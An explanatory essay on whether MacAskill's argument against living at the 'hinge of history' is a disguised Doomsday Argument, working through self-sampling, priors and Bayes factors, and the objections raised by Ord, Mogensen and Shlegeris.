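# Is MacAskill's hinge-of-history argument a disguised doomsday argument?

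## Self-sampling, the Doomsday Argument and MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we are living at the most influential time there will ever be. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2019 and 2020 that this is very unlikely, because a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would almost never be among the most influential. The Doomsday Argument, which goes back to the 1980s, uses the same sort of random pick to argue that humanity will probably die out soon. Very few people accept the Doomsday Argument, so it matters whether MacAskill's argument is the same one in disguise.

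### Sampling yourself

Both arguments rely on updating probabilities, which a small example can illustrate. You are invited to a workshop, and the organisers have booked either a room for ten or a hall for a thousand. You think the two equally likely. That 50% is your *prior*, the probability you give to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. At the door someone hands you badge number 7. Your chance of getting that badge was 1 in 10 if there are ten guests and 1 in 1,000 if there are a thousand. The evidence is therefore 100 times more probable if the workshop is small, and this ratio is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Here even odds become 100 to 1 for the small workshop, so your *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is about 99%.

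The step from the badge to "1 in 10" assumed that you were equally likely to get any of the badges. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general form of this assumption the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class within whichever world is actual. The *reference class* is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. At the workshop, it is everyone who gets a badge, including the caterers if they take theirs from the same numbered pile. The reference class is harder to choose for humanity, because there are no badges to show who belongs in it.

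Suppose the organisers drew their guests by lot from a town of 100,000. A thousand-seat event was 100 times as likely to include you as a ten-seat one, so even before you see your badge, your invitation favours the hall by 100 to 1. The badge favours the room by 100 to 1, so the two cancel and you are back at 50%. The *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, applies the same reasoning to being alive. It says that your existence favours worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. (The analogy is slightly imperfect, because the town has a register of people who might have been left out, and no such register exists for people who might never have existed.) Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, offers an intuition in support of SIA. If you and I had reason to think that ours were the only conscious minds that would ever emerge, we would probably think ourselves very lucky.

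But SIA has consequences that are hard to accept, as Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher shows. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, one with a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and one with a trillion trillion trillion. A cheap experiment would show which is right. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Mogensen says that something seems to have gone wrong here. Anyone who uses SIA against the Doomsday Argument has to explain what it is.

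### The Doomsday Argument

The best-known version comes from the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. In Mogensen's simplified example, either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live. The smaller total roughly means that we do not survive the dangerous centuries ahead, and on the ordinary evidence about extinction risks you give it a probability of only 5%. You then consider your birth rank, the number of humans born before you plus one, which Mogensen sets at 60 billion. This rank is possible under either total, whereas a rank of 200 billion would have ruled out the smaller one. By SSA, your chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 100 billion if the smaller total is correct, and 1,000 times smaller if the larger one is. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the smaller total.

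| What you take into account | Odds, 100 trillion to 100 billion | Probability of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence only | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Then birth rank, by SSA | 0.019 to 1 | about 98% |
| Ordinary evidence and SIA, before birth rank | 19,000 to 1 | about 0.005% |
| Then birth rank, by SSA | 19 to 1 | 5% |

The jump from 5% to 98% is the Doomsday Argument, and it uses no evidence about particular threats such as viruses or weapons. The last two rows show the standard way to avoid it. Under SIA, an early birth rank is still evidence for a short future, but the long future starts with a probability that is higher by exactly enough to cancel that evidence. The cancellation holds for any pair of totals, because both rules use the same ratio of populations, and for any reference class, provided that you use the same one both times.

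Someone who doesn't want to accept SIA can challenge the reference class instead. Bostrom himself argues that reasoning from SSA is sound when its conclusions survive a change of reference class, and that the Doomsday Argument needs strong assumptions about the class. Suppose, as in an example from the online notes *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*, that the galaxy turned out to contain trillions of self-replicating probes and nobody could agree whether they were conscious. If they are not observers, the calculation above doesn't change. If they are, and there are five trillion of them, the two totals become 5.1 trillion and 105 trillion, the Bayes factor falls from 1,000 to about 21, and the probability of the smaller human total falls from 98% to 52%. It seems odd that our expectations for humanity should depend on whether the probes are conscious.

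Mogensen is not much moved by this. He points out that any theory of induction that lets frequencies guide belief has to pick reference classes, so the problem isn't unique to the Doomsday Argument. He offers this as a reason to move on, not as a refutation. That seems right, because even if every such theory shares the problem, we still don't know which class to choose here.

### MacAskill's claim and its prior

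The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that we live during it. He added that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. He did not argue for these claims in print. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) thought that longtermists (people who think the very long-run effects of our actions matter most) gave the idea far too high a probability. He had noticed that they tended to put it above 10%, and that many of those he knew put it above 30%.

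In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a chapter written for a volume on Parfit's legacy, MacAskill (2020) defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. The measure depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they chose not to. The measure also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could determine the fate of the species but had no way of knowing it would not count as highly influential.

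Two views of the future lead people to believe that we live at the hinge of history. On the *time of perils* view, extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive. On the *value lock-in* view, some technology will soon let one set of values control the future indefinitely. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with this view, expect that technology to be AI that surpasses humans. MacAskill's reply to both views has three premises: the hinge hypothesis has a tiny prior, there is something fishy about it, and the evidence is too weak to make up for either.

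MacAskill made several attempts to state the prior, and in the last he openly used the same sampling rule as the Doomsday Argument. In his 2019 post, he counted centuries. He took a trillion years as a rough end of time and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, which makes an expected one million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. Late centuries have fewer people left to affect, so he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of history, which gives 1 in 100,000.

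William Kiely, a commenter on the post, noticed that MacAskill had wrongly averaged the possible lengths of history before dividing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation ends this century and a 90% chance that it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries from now. The average is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives this century roughly a 1 in 900 chance of being the most influential one remaining. But if this is the last century, it is the most influential one remaining by default, so the correct probability is 10% plus 90% of one thousandth, or 10.09%. MacAskill replied that he had "messed up this bit" and should simply have assumed a large future, since those are the futures a longtermist can do most about, and spread the prior over that. In Kiely's example, this removes the 10% and leaves only the 0.09%.

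Kiely still objected that some challenge in the near future might decide whether the future is large at all, and that people who avoided it would live in a small world in which their choices had mattered enormously. He has a point, and MacAskill's own measure supports it, since influentialness depends on what people could have done.

In March 2020 MacAskill edited the post to state the prior properly. Conditional on civilisation lasting for *n* centuries, the probability that our century is the most influential is 1/*n*. He added that this follows from SSA, and that using it doesn't require debating SIA, because one can take any distribution over population sizes as given.

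By then MacAskill had also switched from counting centuries to counting people. The philosopher Toby Ord had urged this in the comments, although his main complaint was that the prior should fall over time instead of staying flat, and MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people. The claim at issue in MacAskill's chapter is therefore that you and I are among the tiny group of people with the most influence, out of an astronomically large total population. The rule for the prior is now general. If a population has *n* people, the prior probability that you are among the *m* people with the most of some property is *m*/*n*. This sounds like common sense when applied to being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland, for which your prior should be 100 in 5.4 million.

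Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, and even at only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If people settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would be a trillion trillion. MacAskill takes "among the very most influential" to mean, for example, the top million. With a population of a trillion trillion, the prior is then 1 in 10^18, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With a more modest hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 10^8, and he uses this figure in the rest of the argument.

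### Fishiness and the weight of the evidence

MacAskill grants that a low prior is not enough to reject a claim. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the order you see had a prior of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe what you see. He thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is different because it resembles dealing the pack in perfect order, two to ace of clubs, then two to ace of diamonds, and so on. Perfect order is exactly as improbable as any other order from a shuffled pack, but it is quite likely if nobody shuffled. Even someone who had been nearly sure of the shuffle should doubt it after seeing perfect order. MacAskill calls an improbable claim *fishy* when a not-too-improbable rival of this kind would account for the evidence.

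The rival explanation for an apparent hinge of history is that we are reasoning badly. MacAskill compares the probability that we reason poorly and seem to be at the hinge with the probability that we reason correctly and seem to be at the hinge. He says the first is far larger but gives no numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we reason poorly about such things, and that poor reasoners see a hinge 1% of the time. The first probability is then 1 in 1,000. If good reasoners see a hinge only when they are at one, and the prior for that is 1 in 100 million, the second probability is about 1 in 110 million. Poor reasoning is then roughly 100,000 times more likely than good reasoning. With a prior of 1 in 20, however, good reasoning is 45 times more likely. The fishiness argument therefore depends mostly on the tiny prior, and anyone who rejects that prior can dismiss the argument too.

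We have independent reasons to distrust our judgement. Current events are more salient than those in the distant past or the future; in ancient China, the Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more done about extinction risk, including MacAskill, would also be glad if others believed the risk was high. MacAskill's post adds that people have a poor track record, having exaggerated the dangers of bicycles, trains and horse manure, among other things, though he admits that these are anecdotes and says he dislikes using biases to dismiss an argument outright. One commenter replied that people have made the opposite mistake too, since Lucretius and Newton both explained away the inventions of their day as a young world catching up and missed how unusual their times were. MacAskill correctly answered that a substantial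 rate of missed hinges doesn't justify a high posterior.

Raising a prior of 1 in 100 million to a posterior of 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill estimates that a randomised controlled trial that just reaches significance (a p-value of 0.05) supplies a factor of around 3, and says that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. (A footnote mistakenly gives the formula for the posterior odds as the Bayes factor, but the arithmetic in the text uses the right formula.) The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal and mostly do not rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and outsiders had by then done little to test them. He asks why anyone should give them three million times the weight of a decent trial.

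The comparison with trials is weaker than it looks, because enormous Bayes factors are easy to get in some settings, such as when you see how a pack of cards has been dealt. The 2019 post has a better argument, which is that false alarms limit the strength of the evidence for a hinge. If we were at the hinge, we would almost certainly see signs of it. If we were not, we might still see such signs, perhaps with a probability of 1%, which is the rate if just one century in the last 10,000 years had strong-seeming evidence of being the hinge. MacAskill thinks that figure is conservative, given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the two world wars. On these numbers the Bayes factor is at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

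MacAskill himself also accepts an informal argument that shifts the probability much more than that. The world economy grows at around 3.5% a year. Even 2% a year, kept up for 10,000 years, would give 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth has to be a brief phase. He concludes that anyone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least 10% to its falling within a stretch of 10,000 years that includes ours. Against a flat prior over a billion years, that raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, a Bayes factor of roughly 10,000. He replies that the argument cannot single out our own lifetimes from the next few thousand years. That objection seems right, but it is narrower than the complaint about informal arguments in general, which does not hold up.

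A believer could make the weaker claim that our time is enormously influential, but not the most influential. MacAskill replies in his 2019 post that being in the top ten is only ten times likelier, a priori, than being first. A believer could also compare us only with the people of the next thousand years, since nobody can reliably pass resources on for much longer than that, and this comparison bears on whether to spend now or invest for later. MacAskill admits that this restricted claim is much more plausible. If a hundred billion people live in that millennium, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, and a Bayes factor of about 10,000 would be enough. He still thinks it unlikely a priori that we happen to be the people who can do the most good.

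In 2019, MacAskill put his posterior for the claim about centuries between 0.1% and 1%, a range he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

### A conjunction and a footnote

From Kiely's correction onwards, the priors concern the joint claim that we are among the most influential people ever and that the future is vast. The 1 in 100 million is the probability that we are among the most influential people, given a vast future. The probability that both are true is even lower, since the future may not be vast. A low joint probability doesn't determine which claim to reject. One can doubt that we are so influential, or accept that we are and doubt that the future is vast, which sounds much like the conclusion of the Doomsday Argument.

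When readers asked MacAskill in 2019 for his view on anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence and position, he replied that his argument did not depend on it because he had already conditioned on the number of people in the world. In footnote 21 of the chapter, a note he had already included in the September 2020 working paper, he writes that the argument is "not merely a version of the Doomsday argument". He accepts SIA and agrees that it neutralises the Doomsday Argument, but says there is still the question of whether we are among the most influential people ever. He refers the reader to Mogensen's paper for an in-depth explanation.

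## Ord's objection: should the prior fall over time?

In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, Toby Ord agreed that no available evidence could raise a prior as low as MacAskill's to a serious probability. But he rejected the prior itself, which he said mostly determined MacAskill's conclusion. This surprised MacAskill, who had expected them to disagree about how much weight to give the arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in.

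### A prior that falls over time

Spreading a prior evenly over human history requires picking an end date, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary because nobody knows when history will end. Ord's general rule is that when a domain extends indefinitely in one direction, the probability should shrink as you move further out.

He also argued, for this case specifically, that some pivotal events rule out later ones. If humanity dies out in the 22nd century, it can't die out in the 23rd, and a permanent lock-in of one set of values prevents any later lock-in. So even if the danger is the same in every century, the event is more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one. With a danger of 1% per century, the chance that it first strikes in the first century is 1%, but in the 101st it is only about 0.37%, because the event will probably have happened already.

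We don't know the danger per century. Laplace's rule of succession handles this by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of getting through *n* centuries without the event is 1/(*n*+1), and the chance of getting through *n*+1 is 1/(*n*+2). Dividing the second by the first gives (*n*+1)/(*n*+2) as the chance that the next century is also uneventful, which leaves 1/(*n*+2) for the event. Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on dangers close to 0 or 1. It gives 1/(2*n*+2), and he noted that this makes his own case slightly harder.

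*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened in that time, the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 by the Jeffreys prior. Ord then argued that we should measure time in lives, with a clock that ticks whenever a lifetime ends. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as a twentieth of history so far and not as one two-thousandth. On this clock the chance is about 5% by Laplace's rule and 2.5% by the Jeffreys prior. (Another commenter pointed out that people now live longer, and that counting years of life would raise these figures to about 1 in 7 and 1 in 14.)

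Raising a 5% prior to 10% takes a Bayes factor of just over 2, and raising a 2.5% prior to 10% takes a factor of just over 4. MacAskill assigns a Bayes factor of 3 to a single barely significant trial. Ord concluded that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a prior like his.

Ord did not claim to have found the one correct prior, and compared choosing priors to choosing axioms. He and MacAskill both appealed to a kind of indifference, but indifference alone doesn't determine the prior. MacAskill treats each century as equally likely to be the most influential, while Ord treats each as equally likely to contain the pivotal event if it hasn't happened yet. A later commenter got a third prior, which declines exponentially, by requiring that someone who woke up knowing nothing should make the same forecast whatever the date.

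### Gott's prior and the charge of proving too much

Ord brought doomsday reasoning into this exchange in a bracketed aside, where he said that his prior also follows from the version of the Doomsday Argument that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993. Gott assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in humanity's lifespan, so there is an *x*% chance that we are in the first *x*% of it. If 100 billion people have lived so far, there is a 50% chance that the total will exceed 200 billion, a 10% chance that it will exceed a trillion, and in general a 1/*k* chance that it will exceed *k* times the number so far.

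Laplace's rule gives the same forecast if the event is the end of humanity. After a long run of *n* periods without the event, the chance of reaching *kn* periods without it is very nearly 1/*k*. The Jeffreys prior gives a higher chance, roughly 1 over the square root of *k*. Its median forecast is that three times as many people will live in the future as have lived in the past, while under Laplace's rule the two numbers are the same. Ord's aside is therefore exactly right about Laplace's rule but only roughly right about the Jeffreys prior, which he prefers.

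Carter and Leslie's version starts from your own prior for the total population, while Gott's gives a forecast directly. One commenter asked Ord why he called Gott's result a prior. The question is fair, because Carter and Leslie's method yields the same forecast if your prior gives each total a probability inversely proportional to its size. Someone with evidence about extinction risk would start from a different prior.

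Ord charged that MacAskill's argument "proves too much", but he did not say it was a doomsday argument. If humanity went extinct or locked in its values next century, it would be no great surprise if this century or the next turned out to be the most influential. Suppose such an event gave the century it happened in a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential. If a century's prior of being the most influential is 1 in a million, the prior for such an event in that century can be at most 1 in 100,000. Ord found it fishy that one could learn this without studying any danger, and that hardly any evidence could change it.

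He likened this to Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, who tells physicists to skip their experiment. The comparison is loose, because Bostrom's case was aimed at SIA and MacAskill's prior comes from SSA. But *Another presumptuous philosopher* (Häggström 2022) gives a matching case against SSA. In it, humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has eliminated every risk of early extinction. The physicists' two theories differ over how long the world will last, and so over how many observers it will hold. A philosopher who relies on SSA announces that the theory with fewer observers is a trillion times more likely. Häggström notes that this is Carter's reasoning with the details changed. The case doesn't count against MacAskill, because he also accepts SIA, and the two rules cancel once you know your birth rank. But Bostrom's original case, in which nobody knows their rank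 among all observers in the cosmos, still does.

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković add a sequel to the original thought experiment that is closer to Ord's objection. The philosopher puts the odds against a theory at a trillion to one and bets accordingly, then loses ten thousand dollars when an experiment favours the theory. Because the experiment misleads one time in a million, the result only shortens his odds to a million to one against, and he happily bets again. Ord worried that MacAskill's prior would make us treat evidence of danger in the same way.

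This objection works against MacAskill's original 2019 post. It is weaker against the restated claim, which concerns only worlds with an enormous future. None of those worlds includes extinction next century, so we can't infer anything about extinction from a low prior for the restated claim. We can still infer a lot about lock-in, because locked-in values could govern trillions of people, so Ord's objection still applies there. Ord himself didn't consider it decisive.

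### Are they talking about the same thing?

MacAskill found three claims extraordinary when taken together: that almost everything about the fate of the universe is decided at one point in time, that this point is basically now, and that almost nobody else has noticed. He said that if some choice of prior made these claims unremarkable, he would feel that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat".

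MacAskill's more precise reply was that he and Ord were assigning priors to different propositions. Ord's was that a lock-in or an extinction happens this century, and MacAskill's was that he is one of the most influential people ever. Applying indifference to several propositions at once can produce contradictory probabilities, so you have to choose where to apply it. MacAskill chose his proposition because he knows the frequency, since exactly one person in any population is the most influential. His proposition also matters more for deciding what to do. If a lock-in is likely but only later people will be able to affect it, we should save our resources for them.

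Ord answered that the propositions are linked, since a century that contains such an event has a decent chance of being the most influential, provided that people can influence the event. This works better for centuries than for people, so Ord's 5% can't directly replace MacAskill's prior about people. Suppose that a world of eight billion people has a 5% chance of a pivotal event, and that if it happens, the million most influential people are all among them. A randomly chosen person then has only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being in that million. Knowing that you are one of the few people trying to influence the long-run future, which MacAskill also counted as evidence, can bring your chance much closer to 5%.

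MacAskill's other objections were to Laplace's rule itself. The first person ever to live would use it to conclude she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. In a world that will contain three people, the rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three has to be the most influential.

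Ord said that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives like these when the total population is fixed. He would use it when the population is radically uncertain, or when one occurrence prevents later ones. That seems a good answer to both examples. The missing quarter in the three-person world is the chance that the event happens in none of the three lifetimes. Such a chance makes no sense for "strongest person" but is reasonable for lock-in.

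The start date is a bigger problem. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 2,000 for the next century if you count from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, but 1 in 4 or 5 if you count from the start of the industrial revolution, two or three centuries ago. MacAskill thought the uniform prior was less vulnerable to this problem, since being the funniest person in Scotland and being the funniest person in the world are different claims with different frequencies. Ord admitted that a fuzzy starting point causes trouble, but replied that the choice matters less when you count lives, because populations were so small for so long. Counting lives helps if the choice is between early humans and slightly earlier ones, but much less if someone wants to start with the information age.

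MacAskill also worried, with less confidence, about splitting the event into kinds. Laplace's rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values as to a lock-in of Kantian values or of fascist ones. You could then add up enough kinds to make some lock-in this century almost certain. Ord agreed that this was an issue and suggested asking, for each kind of event, over what period you would have expected a 50% chance of it, then scaling the rule to match. The rule would then determine only how to update your estimate as time passes without the event.

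### The event that should already have happened

A prior that puts most of its probability on early times predicts that the event has probably happened already. By Laplace's rule, there is about a 91% chance that it happens in the first ten centuries, and an 8% chance that it happens in the next ninety. (Ord had said that each tenfold stretch of time is equally likely to contain the event. That is true only if you assume, for each stretch, that the event hasn't happened before it begins.)

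| Prior for the event | Chance that it hasn't happened after 2,000 centuries | Chance in the next century if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.05% | 1 in 2,002 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.3% | 1 in 4,002 |
| Even spread over a million centuries | 99.8% | 1 in 998,000 |

Ord conceded that his prior has this problem and MacAskill's doesn't. He said the result for Laplace's rule counts against it but doesn't quite rule it out. The Jeffreys prior does about 25 times better, but it still does badly.

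The concession weakens another of Ord's arguments. He had said that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his would keep the probability of a hinge substantial. MacAskill replied that 2,000 uneventful centuries should count heavily against Ord's prior within the mixture. If you give Laplace's rule and the even spread equal weight today, the chance of a hinge in the next century is about 1 in 4,000. If you give them equal weight at the dawn of humanity and then update on everything since, Laplace's rule keeps only 0.05% of the weight and the chance falls to about 1 in 800,000. Ord said he had assumed equal weights today, that starting from equal weights at the dawn of humanity might be better, and that this would "lessen or eliminate the effect".

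This is MacAskill's best reply, but Ord's stretched rule offers a way around it. If you would have expected a 50% chance of the event over the first 2,000 centuries, our uneventful past is unsurprising, and the chance for the next century is still about 1 in 4,000, or around 2.4% if you count lives. But it is hard to justify that timescale without using our knowledge of how long we have survived. The timescale could be defended on the grounds that nobody in the Stone Age had the means to lock in values or destroy the species, but this relies on evidence about technology rather than a bare prior.

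Other readers looked for a compromise. One proposed averaging over many simple patterns that influence might follow, such as flat, rising, falling or peaked, with more weight on the simpler ones. After allowing for causes acting only forwards in time, he estimated that, for a large future, the most influential moment has about a 2% chance of falling in the next ten centuries. Spread evenly, that is 0.2% per century, much lower than Ord's 5% but hundreds of times higher than MacAskill's starting point. MacAskill accepted that earlier generations deserve more weight, but didn't think it mattered much whether to build this into the prior or treat it as an update.

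In his chapter, MacAskill dealt with the whole exchange in footnote 41 and called Ord's proposal a "red herring". He repeated the objections about the start date (now as sensitivity to the reference class), multiple hypotheses, superlatives and the past. He wrote that the reasons to think early people are more influential, such as living on a single planet during fast growth, belong in the evidence instead of in one's fundamental prior. He also set aside the annual risk of extinction or lock-in. In the economist Philip Trammell's model of when to give, that risk goes into the rate at which we discount the future, not into influentialness.

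The footnote deals with Ord's objection too quickly. It says Ord was modelling the chance that we are among the most influential people, although MacAskill had replied in 2019 that Ord was modelling something else. It also doesn't mention Ord's answer about superlatives. In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin regretted that the chapter doesn't discuss the prior in detail. He found it "pretty weird" to leave out extinction and lock-in risk because of how they are classified in a model the chapter barely mentions. A risk that is counted in the discount rate still bears on whether we should spend now, because a higher discount rate is a reason to spend sooner.

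### Influence over a long future

A deeper objection to Ord, from another commenter, is that on a prior like Gott's, the chance that we have great influence is substantial only because the future may be short. If the future is long, the chance is still tiny. To make it large, Ord would have to add the observation that we live extremely early, which the commenter considered cheating.

Ord replied that he had not assumed this, since his prior gives us only a 1 in a million chance of being in the first millionth of humanity. But he added that the expected number of future people is still infinite. The future has about a 9% chance of being 10 to 100 times the size of the past, and a 0.9% chance of being 100 to 1,000 times its size. The second range is a tenth as likely but ten times as big, so it adds the same amount to the expected number, as does every further tenfold step, without end. He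 thought this was enough to "save existential risk work" from the challenge, although he admitted that it didn't directly answer the point about influence.

The objector compared this with the St Petersburg paradox, a game in which you win 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, but they fall to 199 dollars if the prizes grow by a factor of 1.99 at each step instead of 2. Ord had already granted that his result might be brittle in this way. If we were certain that no more than 10^100 people could ever live, Gott's prior would put the expected total at only about 20 trillion, roughly 200 times the number who have lived so far. With a limit of a trillion trillion people, MacAskill's figure for a modestly settled galaxy, the expected total would be about 3 trillion.

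So the infinite expectation is a poor basis for practical decisions. It also doesn't answer the objection, because a tiny chance of enormous influence can justify a lot of work without making the hinge hypothesis likely. On Gott's prior, the chance that the total reaches a trillion trillion is 1 in 10 trillion.

Ord has a better answer if the pivotal event is lock-in instead of the end of humanity. Laplace's rule doesn't constrain how many people live after a lock-in, so his 5% could include worlds with vast futures. But he can't then say he has assumed nothing about our being early. In those worlds, we would be among the tiny fraction of people who live before the lock-in, so a random member of the whole population would almost certainly live after it.

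### When the size of the future is uncertain

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, defends a much higher prior without giving up SSA. He begins by noting that Parfit's hinge is a time when our survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's hypothesis includes the assumption that astronomically many people will follow us. Mogensen points out that if we knew MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would know that it wasn't going to happen. He suggests assuming only that the *expected* future population is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction soon can accept.

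Let *N* be the number of people who live from now on, in millions. SSA says that if *N* has some definite value *n*, the chance that you are among the million most influential of them is 1/*n*. If you are unsure of *N*, you have to average these chances, weighting each by the probability of that value:

Pr(among the top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

Kiely found that the 2019 post mistakenly used 1/E(*N*) instead of E(1/*N*), as Mogensen acknowledges. The two can be very different, because E(1/*N*) is dominated by small populations and E(*N*) by large ones.

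In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. Then *N* is 7,700 with probability 10%, which contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. If the other 90% is assigned to a future of a trillion trillion people, it adds a negligible amount, less than 1 in 10^18. The prior is therefore thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion. It is still fairly low, because even in the last generation only one person in 7,700 belongs to the top million. But a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise it to 10%, instead of the 10 million that MacAskill asked for.

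MacAskill could try to lower the prior again by including people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion, so the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that past people don't matter to the choice between spending and investing, since we can't send them anything. MacAskill also believes that we are more influential than they were, and uses this in a separate argument that influence has been rising and will continue to rise.

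Mogensen's calculation is correct, but almost all of the increase comes from worlds in which humanity is about to end. In his example, the chance that we are among the top million and also have a trillion trillion successors is still slightly under 1 in 10^18. The calculation therefore doesn't support that conjunction, which is what MacAskill set out to attack.

The conjunction is a fair target for many believers in the hinge. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever, out of trillions upon trillions. Someone who accepts this and gives survival even a 50% chance must also give about a 50% chance to the conjunction, that civilisation survives and we are among the most influential people ever. A believer in Parfit's hinge could dismiss MacAskill's low prior for the conjunction only if they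 thought extinction was nearly certain.

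## What the argument shares with the Doomsday Argument and where it differs

Many longtermists believe that the future will be vast, that we live near its beginning, and that people near the beginning have unusual influence over the rest. Under SSA this combination is very improbable, because a random member of a vast population is very unlikely to live near the start. Proponents of the Doomsday Argument conclude that the future won't be vast. Bostrom's simulation argument is a way to deny that we live near the beginning, because if later civilisations run many detailed simulations of their past, most people who seem to live in the early 21st century are inside one. MacAskill instead denies that people near the beginning have unusual influence.

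A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* drew up a similar list, but wrongly thought that discovering how early we are should make us doubt that early people have much influence. The chance that a random person is among the first 100 billion out of 100 trillion is 1 in 1,000, whether those 100 billion people are powerful or powerless. The Bayes factor between the two possibilities is therefore 1, so earliness by itself is no evidence against influence. Giving up the third belief also leaves our earliness just as improbable, whereas the other two responses remove the improbability, since it isn't surprising to seem early in a short history or in a simulation of an early period.

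### Shlegeris's objection

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this point central to his 2020 reply to MacAskill. He supposed that about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. Being in the most influential century is then only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, which almost everyone believes we are. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that we live in the most influential century should therefore demand nearly as much evidence that we are among those first 100 billion. Shlegeris concluded that MacAskill's reasoning is mostly a reason to doubt that we are early humans with a long future ahead, and that it does little to show that such humans lack influence.

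He also suggested judging whether early times are influential as if we didn't know we lived in one. A single disaster, such as a volcanic eruption, could wipe out a small population on one planet but couldn't reach all of a civilisation spread across distant parts of space. The technology to destroy a civilisation may also arrive before the technology to protect it. These claims don't seem to need extraordinary evidence.

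The arithmetic is clearest in an example that a commenter named Lukas gave in the discussion of *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, one of MacAskill's replies to Shlegeris. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live. Let H be the 10 billion most influential of them and E the 100 billion earliest. A random person has a 10^-90 chance of being in H and a 10^-89 chance of being in E. For someone who knows that they are in E, the chance of being in H is

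P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(E | H) × 10^-90 / 10^-89 = P(E | H) / 10

If the most influential people all live early, P(E | H) is 1 and P(H | E) is 1 in 10. If influence has nothing to do with when people live, P(E | H) is 10^-89 and P(H | E) is 10^-90 again. SSA determines P(H) and P(E) but not P(E | H), which depends on how influence is distributed over history. Someone who gives even a 10% chance to the most influential people all living early gets a P(H | E) of at least 1 in 100.

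Another commenter made a similar point with a lottery. Alice has matched seven of the winning numbers when her phone battery dies, and she wonders whether giving the jackpot to a research institute would do any good. She would be silly to reason that, because winning *and* doing good with the money is astronomically unlikely, she needs astronomically strong evidence that the donation would help. The improbability comes from winning, and she has already matched most of the numbers.

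### What remains of MacAskill's argument

Shlegeris also objected, much as Ord had, that the 2019 post implied far too little danger. If every century is equally dangerous, its figures put the risk of extinction per century at about one in a billion. MacAskill answered that his restated prior does not imply this. He said we could lack influence because the risk will stay high for many centuries, because it will be higher later, or because we can't do anything about it. Shlegeris accepted this but stood by his other objections.

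MacAskill called Lukas's reasoning about earliness "exactly right" and agreed that living so early warrants an enormous update towards thinking we are unusually influential. He thought the update should be smaller than Ord's prior implies, but had no stable view of its size. Early influence is favoured because people can influence only what comes after them and because a lock-in would shut out later people, though later people can draw on more accumulated knowledge.

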